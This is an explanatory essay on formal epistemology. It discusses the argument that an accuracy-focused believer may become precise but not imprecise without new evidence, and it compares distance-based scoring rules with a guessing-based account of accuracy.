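# Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily: changing between precise and imprecise credences without new evidence

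## What are imprecise credences, and what is it to dilate or contract arbitrarily?

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Some philosophers think that a rational person can have an imprecise credence, which spans a range of numbers. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily* (2022), ask whether someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason not to switch between a precise and an imprecise credence without new evidence. They answer that she has a reason to avoid becoming imprecise, but none to avoid becoming precise.

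Whether it is rational to switch between precise and imprecise credences without new evidence depends on how one measures accuracy. The standard approach scores credences by their distance from the truth, and Builes and colleagues argue that it permits switching in both directions. They favor a rival approach, based on the guesses that a credence supports, which treats the two switches differently. They criticize the standard way of measuring accuracy but do not argue that people should never have imprecise credences.

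### Why have an imprecise credence at all?

Bayesianism, the orthodox view, represents a rational person's whole state of belief with a single probability function. The function assigns each proposition a number, the person's credence in it, and obeys the laws of probability, so the numbers for a proposition and its negation add up to 1. This seems right for a coin you know to be fair, where your credence in heads is 0.5. But Anna Mahtani's paper *The Dispositional Account of Credence* gives the example of the proposition that your neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her cupboard. Probably no number comes to mind. If pressed, you might say 0.356, but you would have no reason to prefer that to 0.357. You might still refuse to go below 0.1 or above 0.8.

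Defenders of imprecise credences model this with a set of probability functions, called your representor. The functions in the set might between them give sardines every probability from 0.1 to 0.8. A common picture, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), is a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and who together represent your state of mind. You have a definite opinion where the members all agree, but not where they disagree. The set also holds more information than the ranges alone, because a member that gives 0.3 to sardines gives 0.7 to no sardines, and two separate intervals would not record that link.

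One motive for this is psychological realism, but the more ambitious claim is about evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, collects several statements of it. Isaac Levi held that a person can judge quite coolly that her evidence makes any definite number arbitrary. James M. Joyce, who credits Levi and Richard Jeffrey with seeing the point early, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view more brainpower wouldn't help. A perfect reasoner with your evidence about the cupboard would also go wrong by settling on 0.356. (Elga himself rejects the view, because he thinks that no acceptable rule connects imprecise credences to choices between bets.)

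Suppose you have watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and you have another coin of unknown bias. An orthodox Bayesian who treats heads and tails alike has a credence of 0.5 in heads for both, despite having a good deal of evidence about the first coin's bias and none about the second's. A representor can reflect this difference by assigning 0.5 to heads for the familiar coin and a wide range for the unknown one. Orthodox Bayesians correctly reply that the two credences differ in how easily further evidence would change them, but this doesn't make the present opinions any less alike.

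Having no opinion also differs from being evenly balanced, and Builes and colleagues mention a pattern of confidence that shows this. You are more confident that a coin with a 51% chance of heads will land heads than that a fair coin will. Yet you may be unable to rank the claim about sardines against either outcome. No single credence in that claim fits this pattern, because a credence equal to 0.5 is lower than 0.51.

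### Two changes of mind that need no evidence

In Builes and colleagues' terms, someone *dilates* if she moves from a precise state p to an imprecise state M that contains p. She *contracts* if she moves from an imprecise state M to a precise state p in M. Her evidence stays the same in both cases.

If you go from a credence of 0.4 in the sardines to the range [0.1, 0.8] without new evidence, you have dilated. If you then settle on 0.7, you have contracted. (The numbers are shorthand, because p and M cover everything you have opinions about.) Going directly from 0.4 to 0.7 is neither dilating nor contracting, and the same is true of going from 0.4 to [0.5, 0.8], because that range leaves out 0.4. The definitions also exclude widening a credence that is already imprecise. Builes and colleagues set that case aside because both states then contain many functions, and it is unclear how to combine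 their evaluations of the change.

The word "dilation" can be confusing here because it already had a settled meaning in statistics and philosophy, where it refers to an effect of evidence on a credence. We can call the changes that Builes and colleagues discuss *arbitrary dilation* and *arbitrary contraction*, and the older phenomenon *evidential dilation*.

### Evidential dilation and White's coin

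The best-known example of evidential dilation comes from Roger White. Let P be the proposition about the sardines. Your neighbour, who knows whether P is true, writes whichever of "P" and "not-P" is true on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. She has painted over the faces, so you can't tell which side is heads. She tosses the coin and it lands with "P" showing. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

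Take one member of your representor, and let x be its credence in P. It treats the toss as independent of what is in the cupboard, so it spreads its confidence over four cases:

| Sardines? | Toss | Side showing | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | heads | "P" | x/2 |
| P | tails | "not-P" | x/2 |
| not-P | heads | "not-P" | (1 − x)/2 |
| not-P | tails | "P" | (1 − x)/2 |

The "P" side lands up in the top and bottom rows, whose probabilities add up to 1/2. Heads accounts for x/2 of that, so Pr(heads | the P side lands up) = x. Similarly, Pr(heads | the not-P side lands up) = 1 − x. This is unsurprising if your credences are precise. If you are 90% sure of the sardines, you are 90% sure that "P" is on the heads side, so seeing "P" should make you 90% confident of heads.

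Suppose your representor spans [0.2, 0.8] for P. Before the toss, every member assigns heads 0.5, since the coin is fair. When "P" shows, each member's credence in heads moves to its own x, so your credence in heads spreads out to [0.2, 0.8]. Had "not-P" shown, each member would have moved to 1 − x, which gives the same range. You therefore knew before the toss that your credence in heads would become less precise whichever side came up.

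Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, give the general definition. Take a set of possible findings, exactly one of which you will learn. It dilates a proposition A if, for every finding E in the set,

inf Pr(A | E) < inf Pr(A) ≤ sup Pr(A) < sup Pr(A | E),

where inf and sup are the lower and upper limits of the values across the representor. Someone with a single probability function is immune, because for her inf Pr(A | E) and sup Pr(A | E) are the same number and the outer inequalities can't both hold. She also never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides something, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that evidential dilation conflicts with this result, and someone who expects it may even pay not to learn.

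*Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman 1993) investigates when dilation occurs. Each possible finding must raise the probability of A for some members of the representor and lower it for others. If A is independent of the findings for every member, dilation cannot occur. White's coin meets the condition. When "P" shows, the probability of heads rises for members with x above 0.5, falls for members with x below 0.5, and stays the same only for a member with x at exactly 0.5.

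That bears on White's objection, which has two parts. First, White thinks it plain that the showing side is irrelevant to heads when you have no idea whether P. But the showing side is irrelevant at x = 0.5, and on the imprecise view, having no idea whether P is different from having a credence of 0.5. The second part is harder to answer. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires your present credence to match what you expect your later, better-informed credence to be. You know that your later credence in heads will be [0.2, 0.8], so it seems that you should adopt [0.2, 0.8] now, even though you know the coin is fair. That would violate the Principal Principle, the norm that your credence should match the known objective chance.

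Joyce replies that the widening reflects the loss of a judgment of independence. Before the toss, heads and P are independent on every member of your representor. Once "P" shows, heads is true if and only if P is, so every member must assign the two the same credence, and your opinion about heads can't be sharper than your opinion about the sardines. If "not-P" had shown, every member would have assigned heads the credence it assigns not-P. The two outcomes leave you with the same interval for heads but different representors. Joyce concludes that there is no single later state to defer to, and that Reflection in this crude form doesn't apply. He seems right about the representors, but it is less clear that this answers the worry, because you know that in either case your later self will have no definite opinion about heads.

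Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, make that last point too, and they also show that the problem isn't limited to imprecise credences. Instead of numerical credences, they assume only that people make judgments of the form "I am at least as confident in p as in q", and that for some pairs a person may make no such judgment. In their version of the case, they replace your neighbour's coin with two coins. One is fair, and the other has a black side and a grey side and a bias you know nothing about. So you are equally confident in heads and tails, but you don't rank black against grey. After both tosses you learn either "heads if and only if black" or "heads if and only if grey".

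Suppose you learn "heads if and only if black". To stay equally confident in heads and tails, you must already have been equally confident in "heads and black" and "tails and grey". Eva and Stern then use a weak norm of coherence: if you are at least as confident in p-without-q as in q-without-p, you should be at least as confident in p as in q. "Heads and black" is heads without grey, and "tails and grey" is grey without heads, so you must be equally confident in heads and grey. By similar reasoning, you must be equally confident in tails and black. Since you were already equally confident in heads and tails, you must also be equally confident in black and grey. But you had made no such judgment, so if you update in the standard way, you lose your opinion about heads and tails. Giving up the weak norm doesn't help much, because Eva and Stern construct a variant in which merely learning how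 the black-and-grey coin landed makes you lose your opinion about the fair one.

They see three possible responses. You could disregard the known chance of heads, rank black and grey as equal, or give up Reflection where your later self has no opinion. They find a drawback in each and don't choose between them. But their result greatly weakens White's case as an objection to imprecise credences in particular, since anyone who distinguishes having no opinion from being equally confident faces the same choice.

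None of this settles whether you may change your state without evidence. Arbitrary dilation begins in a wholly precise state, and a person in such a state can't undergo evidential dilation. In White's case, you were precise about heads but imprecise about P from the beginning. The case most like arbitrary dilation is that of someone who, persuaded by Reflection, widens her credence in heads before the toss. But she too is already imprecise about P, and she has an argument for widening it, which a person who dilates arbitrarily need not have.

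The arguments are also about different things. The debate over White's coin is about whether it is right to respond to evidence by updating every member of a representor on it. If Joyce is right that it is, we still learn nothing about what you may do when no evidence arrives. If White is right that rational people never have imprecise credences, then becoming imprecise is irrational, but only because being imprecise is. That would not explain what is wrong with becoming imprecise without new evidence to someone who thinks imprecise credences can be rational. The usual updating rule leaves your credences unchanged when you get no evidence, but this doesn't explain why you should follow the rule.

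### Accuracy as a reason to stay put

Many people feel that it is irrational to change your beliefs on a whim, but nobody minds much if your taste in music changes for no reason. Builes and colleagues ask what makes beliefs different, and they look for an answer in accuracy. On the approach they adopt, the requirements of rationality come from a concern with having accurate beliefs, so a change of belief is irrational if, judged from your own perspective, it makes your beliefs less accurate.

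This works well for someone who has a precise credence and considers only other precise credences. Suppose your credence that there are sardines is 0.4 and you are tempted to move to 0.6. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared gap between your credence and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if there are sardines and 0 if there aren't. By your current credence, your expected inaccuracy is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24 if you stay at 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.28 if you move to 0.6. In general, with a credence of p, you expect a credence of q to have an inaccuracy of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². This is smallest when q = p, so you expect every other precise credence to be less accurate than your own.

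Philosophers call this feature immodesty, and the most popular measures of accuracy all have it. Given her own opinion and her wish to be accurate, a precise believer therefore has a reason not to switch to another precise credence. But the calculation weighs the possibilities with one probability function and requires a definite inaccuracy for each credence she might adopt. A person with a representor has many probability functions, and it isn't obvious how to measure the inaccuracy of the whole set.

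## Why does measuring accuracy by distance from the truth permit both changes?

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a credence, given whether the proposition is true. Bruno de Finetti used such rules to get honest forecasts. A forecaster announces a number and pays more the further it is from the truth. Because squared error is immodest, it gives her a reason to announce her real credence. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe how Joyce kept de Finetti's mathematics but dropped the payments. For Joyce, the penalty measures inaccuracy, which is bad even when no one pays for it. Epistemic utility theory tries to derive the norms of rational belief from such scores.

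Suppose your credence that there is intelligent life on other planets is 0.1. With squared error, you expect a penalty of 0.09 if you keep that credence and 0.73 if you change it to 0.9, so if you care about accuracy, you won't change it.

One can extend distance-based measures of accuracy to imprecise states by giving the whole state either a single accuracy score or a set of scores. Builes and colleagues argue that both approaches permit arbitrary dilation and contraction.

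### One number for the whole state

The simplest way to give an interval a single accuracy score is to score its midpoint. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler point out that a credence of 0.5 and the interval [0, 1] then get the same penalty whether the proposition is true or false, so someone who holds either one loses no accuracy by switching to the other.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in *Forecasting with imprecise probabilities* (2012) that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule makes every interval uniquely the best when judged by that interval itself. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalised the result. They assume continuity (similar states get similar penalties) and extensionality (the penalty depends only on the credences and on what is true). They also assume that if you regard a state as rational on grounds of accuracy, you must also regard as rational any state that is at least as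 accurate whatever the truth turns out to be.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single proposition. If two states had the same penalty when the proposition is true, one of them would do at least as well as the other when it is false, and so at least as well either way. A person in the other state would then have to regard both as rational, so she could not regard her own as uniquely best. For everyone to regard her own state as uniquely best, each state would therefore need a different penalty for the case where the proposition is true. But an interval has two ends that can vary separately, so the intervals fill a two-dimensional region, while the penalties lie along a line. No continuous function assigns a different point on a line to every point in such a region. Allowing infinite penalties or a few sudden jumps doesn't help, because the rule would have to be discontinuous within every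 region of states, however small. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that a rational person need not regard her own state as uniquely best.

Builes and colleagues need something more specific. They say that for any precise state p there is an imprecise state M that is exactly as accurate as p in every possible world. Besides continuity and extensionality, they assume what they call admissibility: no coherent state, precise or imprecise, has an alternative that beats it in every world. (The proofs use a slightly stronger version, which also excludes alternatives that do better in some worlds and worse in none.)

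*The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) gives the closest proof. As a precise credence that a coin will land heads rises from 0 to 1, its score if the coin does land heads passes through every value from the worst to the best. So for any imprecise state about the coin, some precise credence has the same score if the coin lands heads. The two must also have equal scores if it lands tails, because otherwise one would do better in that case and no worse in the other.

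This proof starts from an imprecise state and finds a precise one, but it doesn't show that the precise one belongs to the imprecise state. Membership matters because moving from p to a set that leaves out p isn't dilation. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that, for a single proposition and under further assumptions about how adding members affects accuracy, the matching precise credence lies between the lower and upper ends of the imprecise state. If that state is an interval that includes its ends, the precise credence is therefore a member.

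That settles the matter for contraction, since every such interval has at least one member that is equally accurate. For dilation we have to start from the precise credence, say 0.4. The interval [0.2, 0.4] matches some credence no higher than 0.4, and [0.4, 0.6] matches one no lower. Now slide the first interval gradually up to the second. Every interval on the way contains 0.4, and if small shifts make only small differences to the score, one of them matches 0.4 exactly. So the claim holds for a single proposition, except perhaps at 0 and 1. (No wider interval has a midpoint of 1, for example.)

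The claim is less secure when a state covers more propositions. Berger and Das, in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, assume that the accuracy of a whole state depends only on the accuracy of its credence in each proposition. Suppose you have a credence of [0, 1] in each face of a die, and that a precise credence of x is exactly as accurate as [0, 1]. Your state is then exactly as accurate as a precise state that assigns x to every face. These credences add up to 4x for a four-sided die and 5x for a five-sided die. The two sums can't both be 1, so at least one of the precise states is incoherent. Joyce proved, under standard assumptions, that every incoherent precise state has a coherent rival that is never less accurate and sometimes more accurate. The same must be true of that rival compared with the equally accurate imprecise state, which contradicts admissibility. Numerical scoring therefore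 faces more serious problems than Builes and colleagues suggest, but the case that it permits dilation is solid only for very simple states.

Even there, under the midpoint rule, you can dilate from 0.1 only to an interval with the same midpoint, such as [0, 0.2]. Going to [0, 1] is as bad as going to 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.09. To show that their conditions are consistent, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a standard of rationality which, under the midpoint rule, lets someone with an interval adopt any state whose midpoint lies inside it. You could then contract from [0, 0.2] to 0.2, and continue through [0, 0.4], 0.4, [0, 0.8], 0.8 and [0.6, 1] to 0.9. This kind of scoring, together with that standard, therefore lets you move from 0.1 to 0.9 in eight steps, although it forbids making the same change in a single step.

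### Delia's shorter route

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report that Joyce would reject scoring an imprecise state's accuracy with a single number, because Joyce thinks that if your confidence is indeterminate, its distance from the truth may be indeterminate too. The natural alternative is to give the state the set of all its members' scores. We then need a way to compare sets. Builes and colleagues consider a strict rule, on which one state is less accurate than another only if every one of its scores is worse than every one of the other's.

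If a precise credence p is a member of an imprecise state M, then p's score is among M's scores. That score can't be worse than itself, so neither state is less accurate than the other. This holds for every imprecise state and each of its members, so the comparison gives no reason to avoid any arbitrary dilation or contraction.

Builes and colleagues illustrate the result with Delia, whose credence in intelligent alien life is 0.1, as her evidence supports. She thinks it would be fun to believe in aliens, but she knows that she can't jump straight to 0.9. So she first adopts [0, 1], and then contracts to 0.9. With squared error, the penalties are:

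| Delia's state | If there is alien life | If there is none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| [0, 1] | everything from 0 to 1 | everything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Neither 0.1 nor 0.9 is ever less accurate than [0, 1], and [0, 1] is never less accurate than either of them. Yet Delia, who starts at 0.1, expects that moving to 0.9 would make her much less accurate. She can still get there through [0, 1], because "not less accurate than" is not transitive, and once she has reached [0, 1], nothing in her state favours 0.1 over 0.9. She learns nothing at any stage, unlike in White's coin case, where evidence widens a credence.

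Treating 0.1 and [0, 1] as incomparable in accuracy, rather than equally accurate, would not rule out either change. Schoenfield argues, as do Berger and Das, that if two states are incomparable in every possible world, then accuracy never favours either of them.

Builes and colleagues use an analogy to explain why distance gives so little guidance. Suppose you are in a dark room and want to be close to the door, which is in either the left or the right wall. Someone offers to make your body wider or narrower. If you become wider, part of you will be closer to the door and part of you further away, whichever wall it is in. It is hard to see why you should accept or refuse.

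### A coin that you know to be fair

The Principal Principle requires a credence of 0.5 in heads if you know a coin is fair and have no special information about how it will land. Builes and colleagues argue that this requirement can't be justified by accuracy if accuracy permits dilation. If [0, 1] is no less accurate than 0.5 however the coin lands, then someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer 0.5. This is a problem even if nobody changes their credence, because someone could start with [0, 1].

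For sets of scores in general, and not only under the strict comparison, "Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily" relies on proofs by Schoenfield and by Berger and Das. But a footnote describes Berger and Das's result as showing that the precise state is no less accurate than the imprecise one. That would mean only that you have no reason to leave 0.5 for [0, 1]. Showing that you have no reason to stay at 0.5 requires the converse, that the imprecise state is no less accurate than the precise one.

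Schoenfield proves that, for a coin toss, neither the precise state nor the imprecise one is more accurate than the other. Suppose you have a credence of [0.2, 0.8] in heads and the same in tails. However the coin lands, you have that credence in one truth and one falsehood, so by extensionality your score is the same either way. The same is true of someone who has 0.5 in each. So if one of these states were more accurate when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when it lands tails, and therefore in every world. Admissibility rules this out for both states. Berger and Das extend the argument to any finite number of possibilities, where the imprecise state assigns the same range to each and the precise one divides its confidence equally. They also assume that any two states are comparable, and conclude that the two are exactly equal in accuracy. Their result is therefore stronger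 than the footnote's description of it, but it needs this extra assumption.

Schoenfield can show that 0.5 is no less accurate than [0.2, 0.8] by assuming only that 0.5 is admissible, meaning that no alternative is more accurate in every world. Few would deny this. To show that [0.2, 0.8] is also no less accurate than 0.5, she has to assume that [0.2, 0.8] is admissible too. As she recognises, someone who thinks that credences should always be precise has no reason to accept this second assumption, and would be glad if it were false.

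The argument relies on the premise that imprecise credences are sometimes permissible. Suppose you know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, and you may have the imprecise credence [0.2, 0.8] in heads. If rationality is only a matter of accuracy, no alternative can be more accurate in every world, since that would make [0.2, 0.8] impermissible. By extensionality, the accuracy of [0.2, 0.8] depends only on the credence itself and how the coin lands, not on what you know about the coin. So no alternative is more accurate in every world even if you know that the coin is fair.

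The argument therefore succeeds against people who accept imprecise credences, measure accuracy by distance from the truth and want to derive every norm of rationality from accuracy. It covers only symmetrical cases, so it doesn't show that you may dilate from a known chance of 0.3. But one exception is enough to undermine the Principal Principle as a general requirement. Schoenfield took the result as a reason for people who care only about accuracy to give up imprecise credences, while Builes and colleagues keep them and look for another measure of accuracy.

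Berger and Das had suggested a solution that keeps the same measure of accuracy. If you know that a coin is fair, every member of [0.2, 0.8] except 0.5 violates the Principal Principle. Richard Pettigrew has argued on grounds of accuracy that precise credences should obey this principle, and perhaps a set of credences is irrational if some of its members are. This would solve the fair coin case, but it requires a new principle, on which a state can be irrational because of its members even if, as a whole, it is no less accurate than the alternatives.

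### Can another measure forbid the moves?

Jason Konek had already proposed a measure that does not require admissibility. It takes a weighted average of the penalties of a state's best and worst members. Suppose the best member gets a weight of 0.8. A credence of 0.5 in heads has only one member, so its penalty is 0.25. For [0.2, 0.8] the penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The imprecise state therefore has the lower penalty whether the coin lands heads or tails.

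Builes and colleagues accept that Konek's view forbids both dilation and contraction, as long as the person's values (the weights) don't change. With equal weights, someone with a precise credence expects to lose accuracy by widening it. With a weight of 0.8 on the best member, someone at [0.2, 0.8] loses accuracy by contracting to 0.5. But they object that values that favour imprecision rule out precise credences. In the example, a person who knows that the coin is fair should still prefer [0.2, 0.8], so the measure conflicts with the principle they wanted to save. Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, had complained that on Konek's view the width of a person's credence depends on what she values, when it should depend on her evidence.

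Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a different score, which compares the lower ends of two intervals first and uses the upper ends to break ties. Someone with a credence of 0.5 who considers moving to [0.2, 0.8] expects a lower end of 0.2 to score worse than 0.5, so they have a reason not to dilate. Builes and colleagues grant that this score gives people a reason to keep whatever state they are in, precise or imprecise. They object that it violates extensionality, because a person with 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails can count as more accurate if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails.

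In Berger and Das's account of the score, this happens because one compares the penalties for heads before those for tails. Schoenfield instead says that the score violates admissibility, because 0.5 beats the imprecise state whether the coin lands heads or tails. That would follow if one began with whichever proposition is true. Either way, the score violates extensionality or admissibility. Extensionality seems harder to give up, since it is strange for the accuracy of an evenly divided opinion to depend on which side of the coin is listed first.

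Carr departs further from the standard picture by measuring distance from the objective chances instead of from the truth. She also denies that an imprecise state has a single degree of accuracy, and considers its best and worst members separately. Her rule first requires you to include every chance that your evidence leaves open, and then to include nothing that makes your worst member less accurate than it has to be. If you know that a coin is fair, the rule gives you 0.5 and forbids [0, 1]. If you know only that the chance is between 0.2 and 0.8, it gives you [0.2, 0.8] and forbids contraction. But Carr admits that it handles other evidence badly. If someone who is 90% reliable tells you that a coin of unknown bias has landed heads, you still can't rule out tails, so your credence in heads has to extend down to 0. Delia would have a similar problem if the present chance of alien life is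 either 0 or 1 and she doesn't know which, because the rule would forbid both staying at 0.1 and settling on 0.9.

One could also keep the set of scores and add a separate norm about how beliefs may change over time. Builes and colleagues credit the idea to Chris Meacham, but doubt that anyone could justify such a norm. Accuracy provides at least a partial justification. When Delia makes her plan, her credence is still 0.1, which gives the whole plan an expected penalty of 0.73. She can therefore reject the plan even if she has no objection to either step alone. That justification doesn't help if she reaches [0, 1] without a plan and then decides to adopt 0.9. A norm about change also doesn't help with the fair coin, because a person who has always had [0, 1] hasn't changed.

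### Paying for an honest interval

In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) study how to get a forecaster with an imprecise credence to report it honestly. They first prove that if the forecaster has only her set of probabilities to go on, no scoring rule makes honest reporting strictly best, and any rule that never penalises it must give every report the same score.

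Singh and colleagues then introduce a decision-maker who acts on the forecast and shares the payoff with the forecaster. To act on an interval such as [0.6, 0.8] for rain, the decision-maker must combine the probabilities in it, for instance by taking a weighted average. If the forecaster knows the weights in advance, she can do just as well by reporting the average alone. So the decision-maker announces only a probability distribution over possible weights, and draws the actual weights after receiving the report. They prove that reporting honestly is then strictly best for the forecaster, provided that every set of weights is possible and each precise probability makes a different action best.

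This gives the forecaster a reason to report her interval, but not an accuracy-based reason to have one. Her reward is a share of someone else's payoff. More importantly, the proof assumes that she evaluates her own prospects with whatever weights the decision-maker draws. If all the weight falls on 0.8, she evaluates them as someone with a credence of 0.8 would, so she is glad that the decision-maker acts on 0.8.

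Suppose the payoff is accuracy itself, so that the decision-maker picks a number and the penalty is its squared distance from the truth. If the forecaster reports [0.6, 0.8] and the draw is equally likely to produce any number in that range, her average penalty is about 0.093 if it rains and 0.493 if it doesn't. If she reports 0.7, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.49. The midpoint therefore does better on average than the honest interval, whether or not it rains. So a believer who cares about her distance from the truth, and has no decision-maker to supply her with weights, would have a reason to contract to 0.7.

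## How does judging credences by their guesses rule out becoming imprecise?

Builes and colleagues argue against dilating using an account of accuracy that one of them, Horowitz, first proposed for precise credences. On this guessing account, you judge a credence by whether it would support true answers if you had to answer a question, rather than by how far it is from the truth.

### Accuracy without scores

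A guess, in this sense, is the proposition you pick when you must choose one of those on offer and care only about picking a true one. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, gives the example of choosing between the propositions that the moon is made of green cheese and that the next seven cars outside the window will all be green Toyotas. Both are almost certainly false, but you should guess the Toyotas.

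A belief state *licenses* a guess if a fully rational person in that state could make it when aiming only at truth. With precise credences, you may guess whichever option you give the highest credence, or any of the options tied for highest. Some guesses are made on a supposition, and these count only if the supposition is true. For example, you might know that someone's pet is either a cat or a lizard, and think it is probably a cat. If you have to guess on the supposition that the pet is green, you should guess that it is a lizard.

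Your credences are more accurate the more they license true guesses instead of false ones. This method doesn't add the guesses up into a score for your whole credal state, so it isn't subject to the proofs that distance-based scores permit dilating.

Guesses can show which of two credences is more accurate, because credences that lead to the same guess on one question can lead to different guesses on another. If it is raining, a credence of 0.8 in rain seems more accurate than one of 0.6, though both lead you to guess rain over no rain. Horowitz describes a game devised by Gabrielle Kerbel, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. Susan has a credence of 0.8 in a true proposition P, and Matthew has 0.6. Each must choose between P and the proposition that a coin with a 70% chance of heads will land heads. Susan guesses P and is right. Matthew guesses heads and is wrong if the coin lands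 tails. Kerbel proves that, over coins of every weighting, the person with the higher credence in a truth can expect to do better. If all weightings are equally likely, someone with a credence of c in P answers correctly with probability 1 − (1 − c)²/2, which is 0.98 for Susan and 0.92 for Matthew.

That formula contains the squared gap between c and the truth, so averaging guesses over these coins leads back to a distance measure. Horowitz prefers not to aggregate guesses, but this has a drawback. A person could be more confident in every truth than in any falsehood without being certain of anything. She would answer every question exactly as an omniscient person would, so the guessing account can't count the omniscient person as more accurate. Horowitz settles for a weaker link between accuracy and closeness to the truth. A higher credence in a truth does at least as well as a lower one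 when paired with any given credence in a falsehood, and it does better for some pairings.

### What may an imprecise person guess?

On the committee picture, you start with the members of a representor and work out your opinions from them. Builes and colleagues start with comparisons. They think that you really are more confident in some things than in others, and that numbers only represent this ordering. On their Comparative View, a probability function c belongs to your representor if and only if, for all propositions P, Q and R:

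- if you are at least as confident in P given R as in Q given R, then c(P | R) ≥ c(Q | R);
- if you are more confident in P given R than in Q given R, then c(P | R) > c(Q | R).

If you can compare every pair of propositions, and you have coherent opinions about enough of them, only one probability function fits your comparisons and you are precise. If you are imprecise, you leave some pairs unranked, and your representor contains every function that fits the comparisons you do make. Suppose you are more confident in rain than in heads on any coin weighted below 0.3, less confident in rain than in heads on any coin weighted above 0.7, and have no view about the coins in between. If every function in your representor gives heads a probability equal to the coin's weighting, your credence in rain is [0.3, 0.7]. Bowen (2023), in *Comparative Beliefs and Imprecise Credences*, also treats comparisons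 as basic, partly because it is natural to say that someone lacks a comparison.

The licensing rule follows from this. You may guess G unless some single alternative seems to you more likely to be true, which means that every member of your representor gives that alternative a higher probability than G. If your credence in P is [0.4, 0.6], you may guess either P or not-P. If your credence in Q is 0.2, you must guess P over Q and not-P over Q.

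The rule can permit some odd collections of guesses. Suppose you have no idea whether a die is loaded, or how. Someone asks whether it will land on 1, then whether it will land on 2, and so on up to 6. The rule lets you answer "1", "2", "3", "4", "5" and "6", although only one of these can be true. Builes and colleagues accept this, because their account considers each question separately. Precise credences can lead to inconsistent guesses too. Someone who is sure that the die is fair should answer "not 1" through "not 6", and these can't all be true. But she knows that she will get five of the six right, and you know that you will get only one.

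### The argument against dilating

Builes and colleagues prove two things about your present state p and any imprecise state M that has p as a member.

*M licenses every guess that p licenses.* If M does not license a guess G, then every member of M gives the same alternative a higher probability than G. Since p is a member of M, p also gives that alternative a higher probability than G, so p does not license G either.

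*M allows some guess that p does not.* Because M is imprecise, it leaves some pair of propositions, A and B, unranked. In state p, you rank every pair. If p gives A the higher probability, you must guess A in state p, but you may guess B in state M. The same reasoning applies if p gives B the higher probability.

That leaves the case where p gives A and B the same probability, r. In state M you aren't equally confident in them, so some member p* gives them different probabilities, at least one of which isn't r. We can compare the proposition with that probability to heads on a coin whose chance of heads is between that probability and r. For example, p might give 0.5 to both A and B, while p* gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to B. If you have to guess between B and heads on a coin with a 0.55 chance of heads, you must guess heads in state p, but you may guess B in state M because p* gives B a higher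 probability than heads.

Builes and colleagues illustrate the result with rain. Your credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.4, and you must choose between rain and heads on a fair coin. You have to guess heads. If you dilate to [0.3, 0.7], you may guess rain, although by your present credence that answer has only a 40% chance of being true and heads has a 50% chance. Other coins give the following results:

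| Chance of heads | Licensed at 0.4 | Licensed at [0.3, 0.7] |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.3 | Rain | Rain |
| From 0.3 to just below 0.4 | Rain | Either |
| Exactly 0.4 | Either | Either |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.7 | Heads | Either |
| Above 0.7 | Heads | Heads |

Suppose you are choosing a belief state to take into an exam with one question, which you don't know in advance. By your present credences, M never gives you a better chance of a true answer than p does, and on some questions it may give you a worse one. So if you care about guessing truly, you should stay at p rather than dilate to M.

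M permits the worse answers without requiring them, so someone could dilate and keep guessing exactly as before, and her answers would be no worse. But once she is in M, she no longer thinks those answers more likely to be true than the new ones, so her beliefs would give her no reason to stick with them.

Delia wanted to go from 0.1 to 0.9 by way of [0, 1], and the argument blocks her first step. When she has to guess either that there is intelligent alien life or that a coin with a 99% chance of heads will land heads, at 0.1 she must guess heads, but at [0, 1] she may guess alien life. By her present credence, the move would risk replacing a guess that is 99% likely to be true with one that is 10% likely. The argument doesn't block her second step, from [0, 1] to 0.9.

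### Does the proof presuppose the Principal Principle?

The proof of the tied case assumes that both p and p* give heads a probability equal to the coin's weighting. The Principal Principle requires this if you know the weighting. But Builes and colleagues want their account to explain why you shouldn't move from 0.5 to [0, 1] when you know that a coin is fair. Most members of [0, 1] violate the principle, so it would be awkward if the explanation assumed that every member obeys it.

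The proof doesn't need that assumption. In a footnote, Horowitz borrows a way to make a proposition slightly more probable without mentioning chances from the statistician Leonard Savage, which is to add "or" and an unlikely series of coin flips. This also works for the tied case. Suppose p gives 0.5 to both heads and tails on the fair coin, and p* gives 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails. Let S be one particular sequence of results in ten tosses of a second coin, and suppose you must guess either "heads" or "tails or S". As long as you think that S might occur when the first coin lands heads, p gives "tails or S" slightly more than 0.5, so in state p you must guess it. The other member, p*, gives it at most 0.4 plus the probability of S. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and p* can give 0.2 or more to at most five of them. So we can choose an S for which p* still makes heads more probable,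 however badly p* fits the chances. M then licenses a guess of heads that p does not.

The guessing account therefore doesn't need to presuppose the principle to rule out moving from a credence of 0.5 to [0, 1]. Like any norm about change, though, it doesn't rule out starting with [0, 1].

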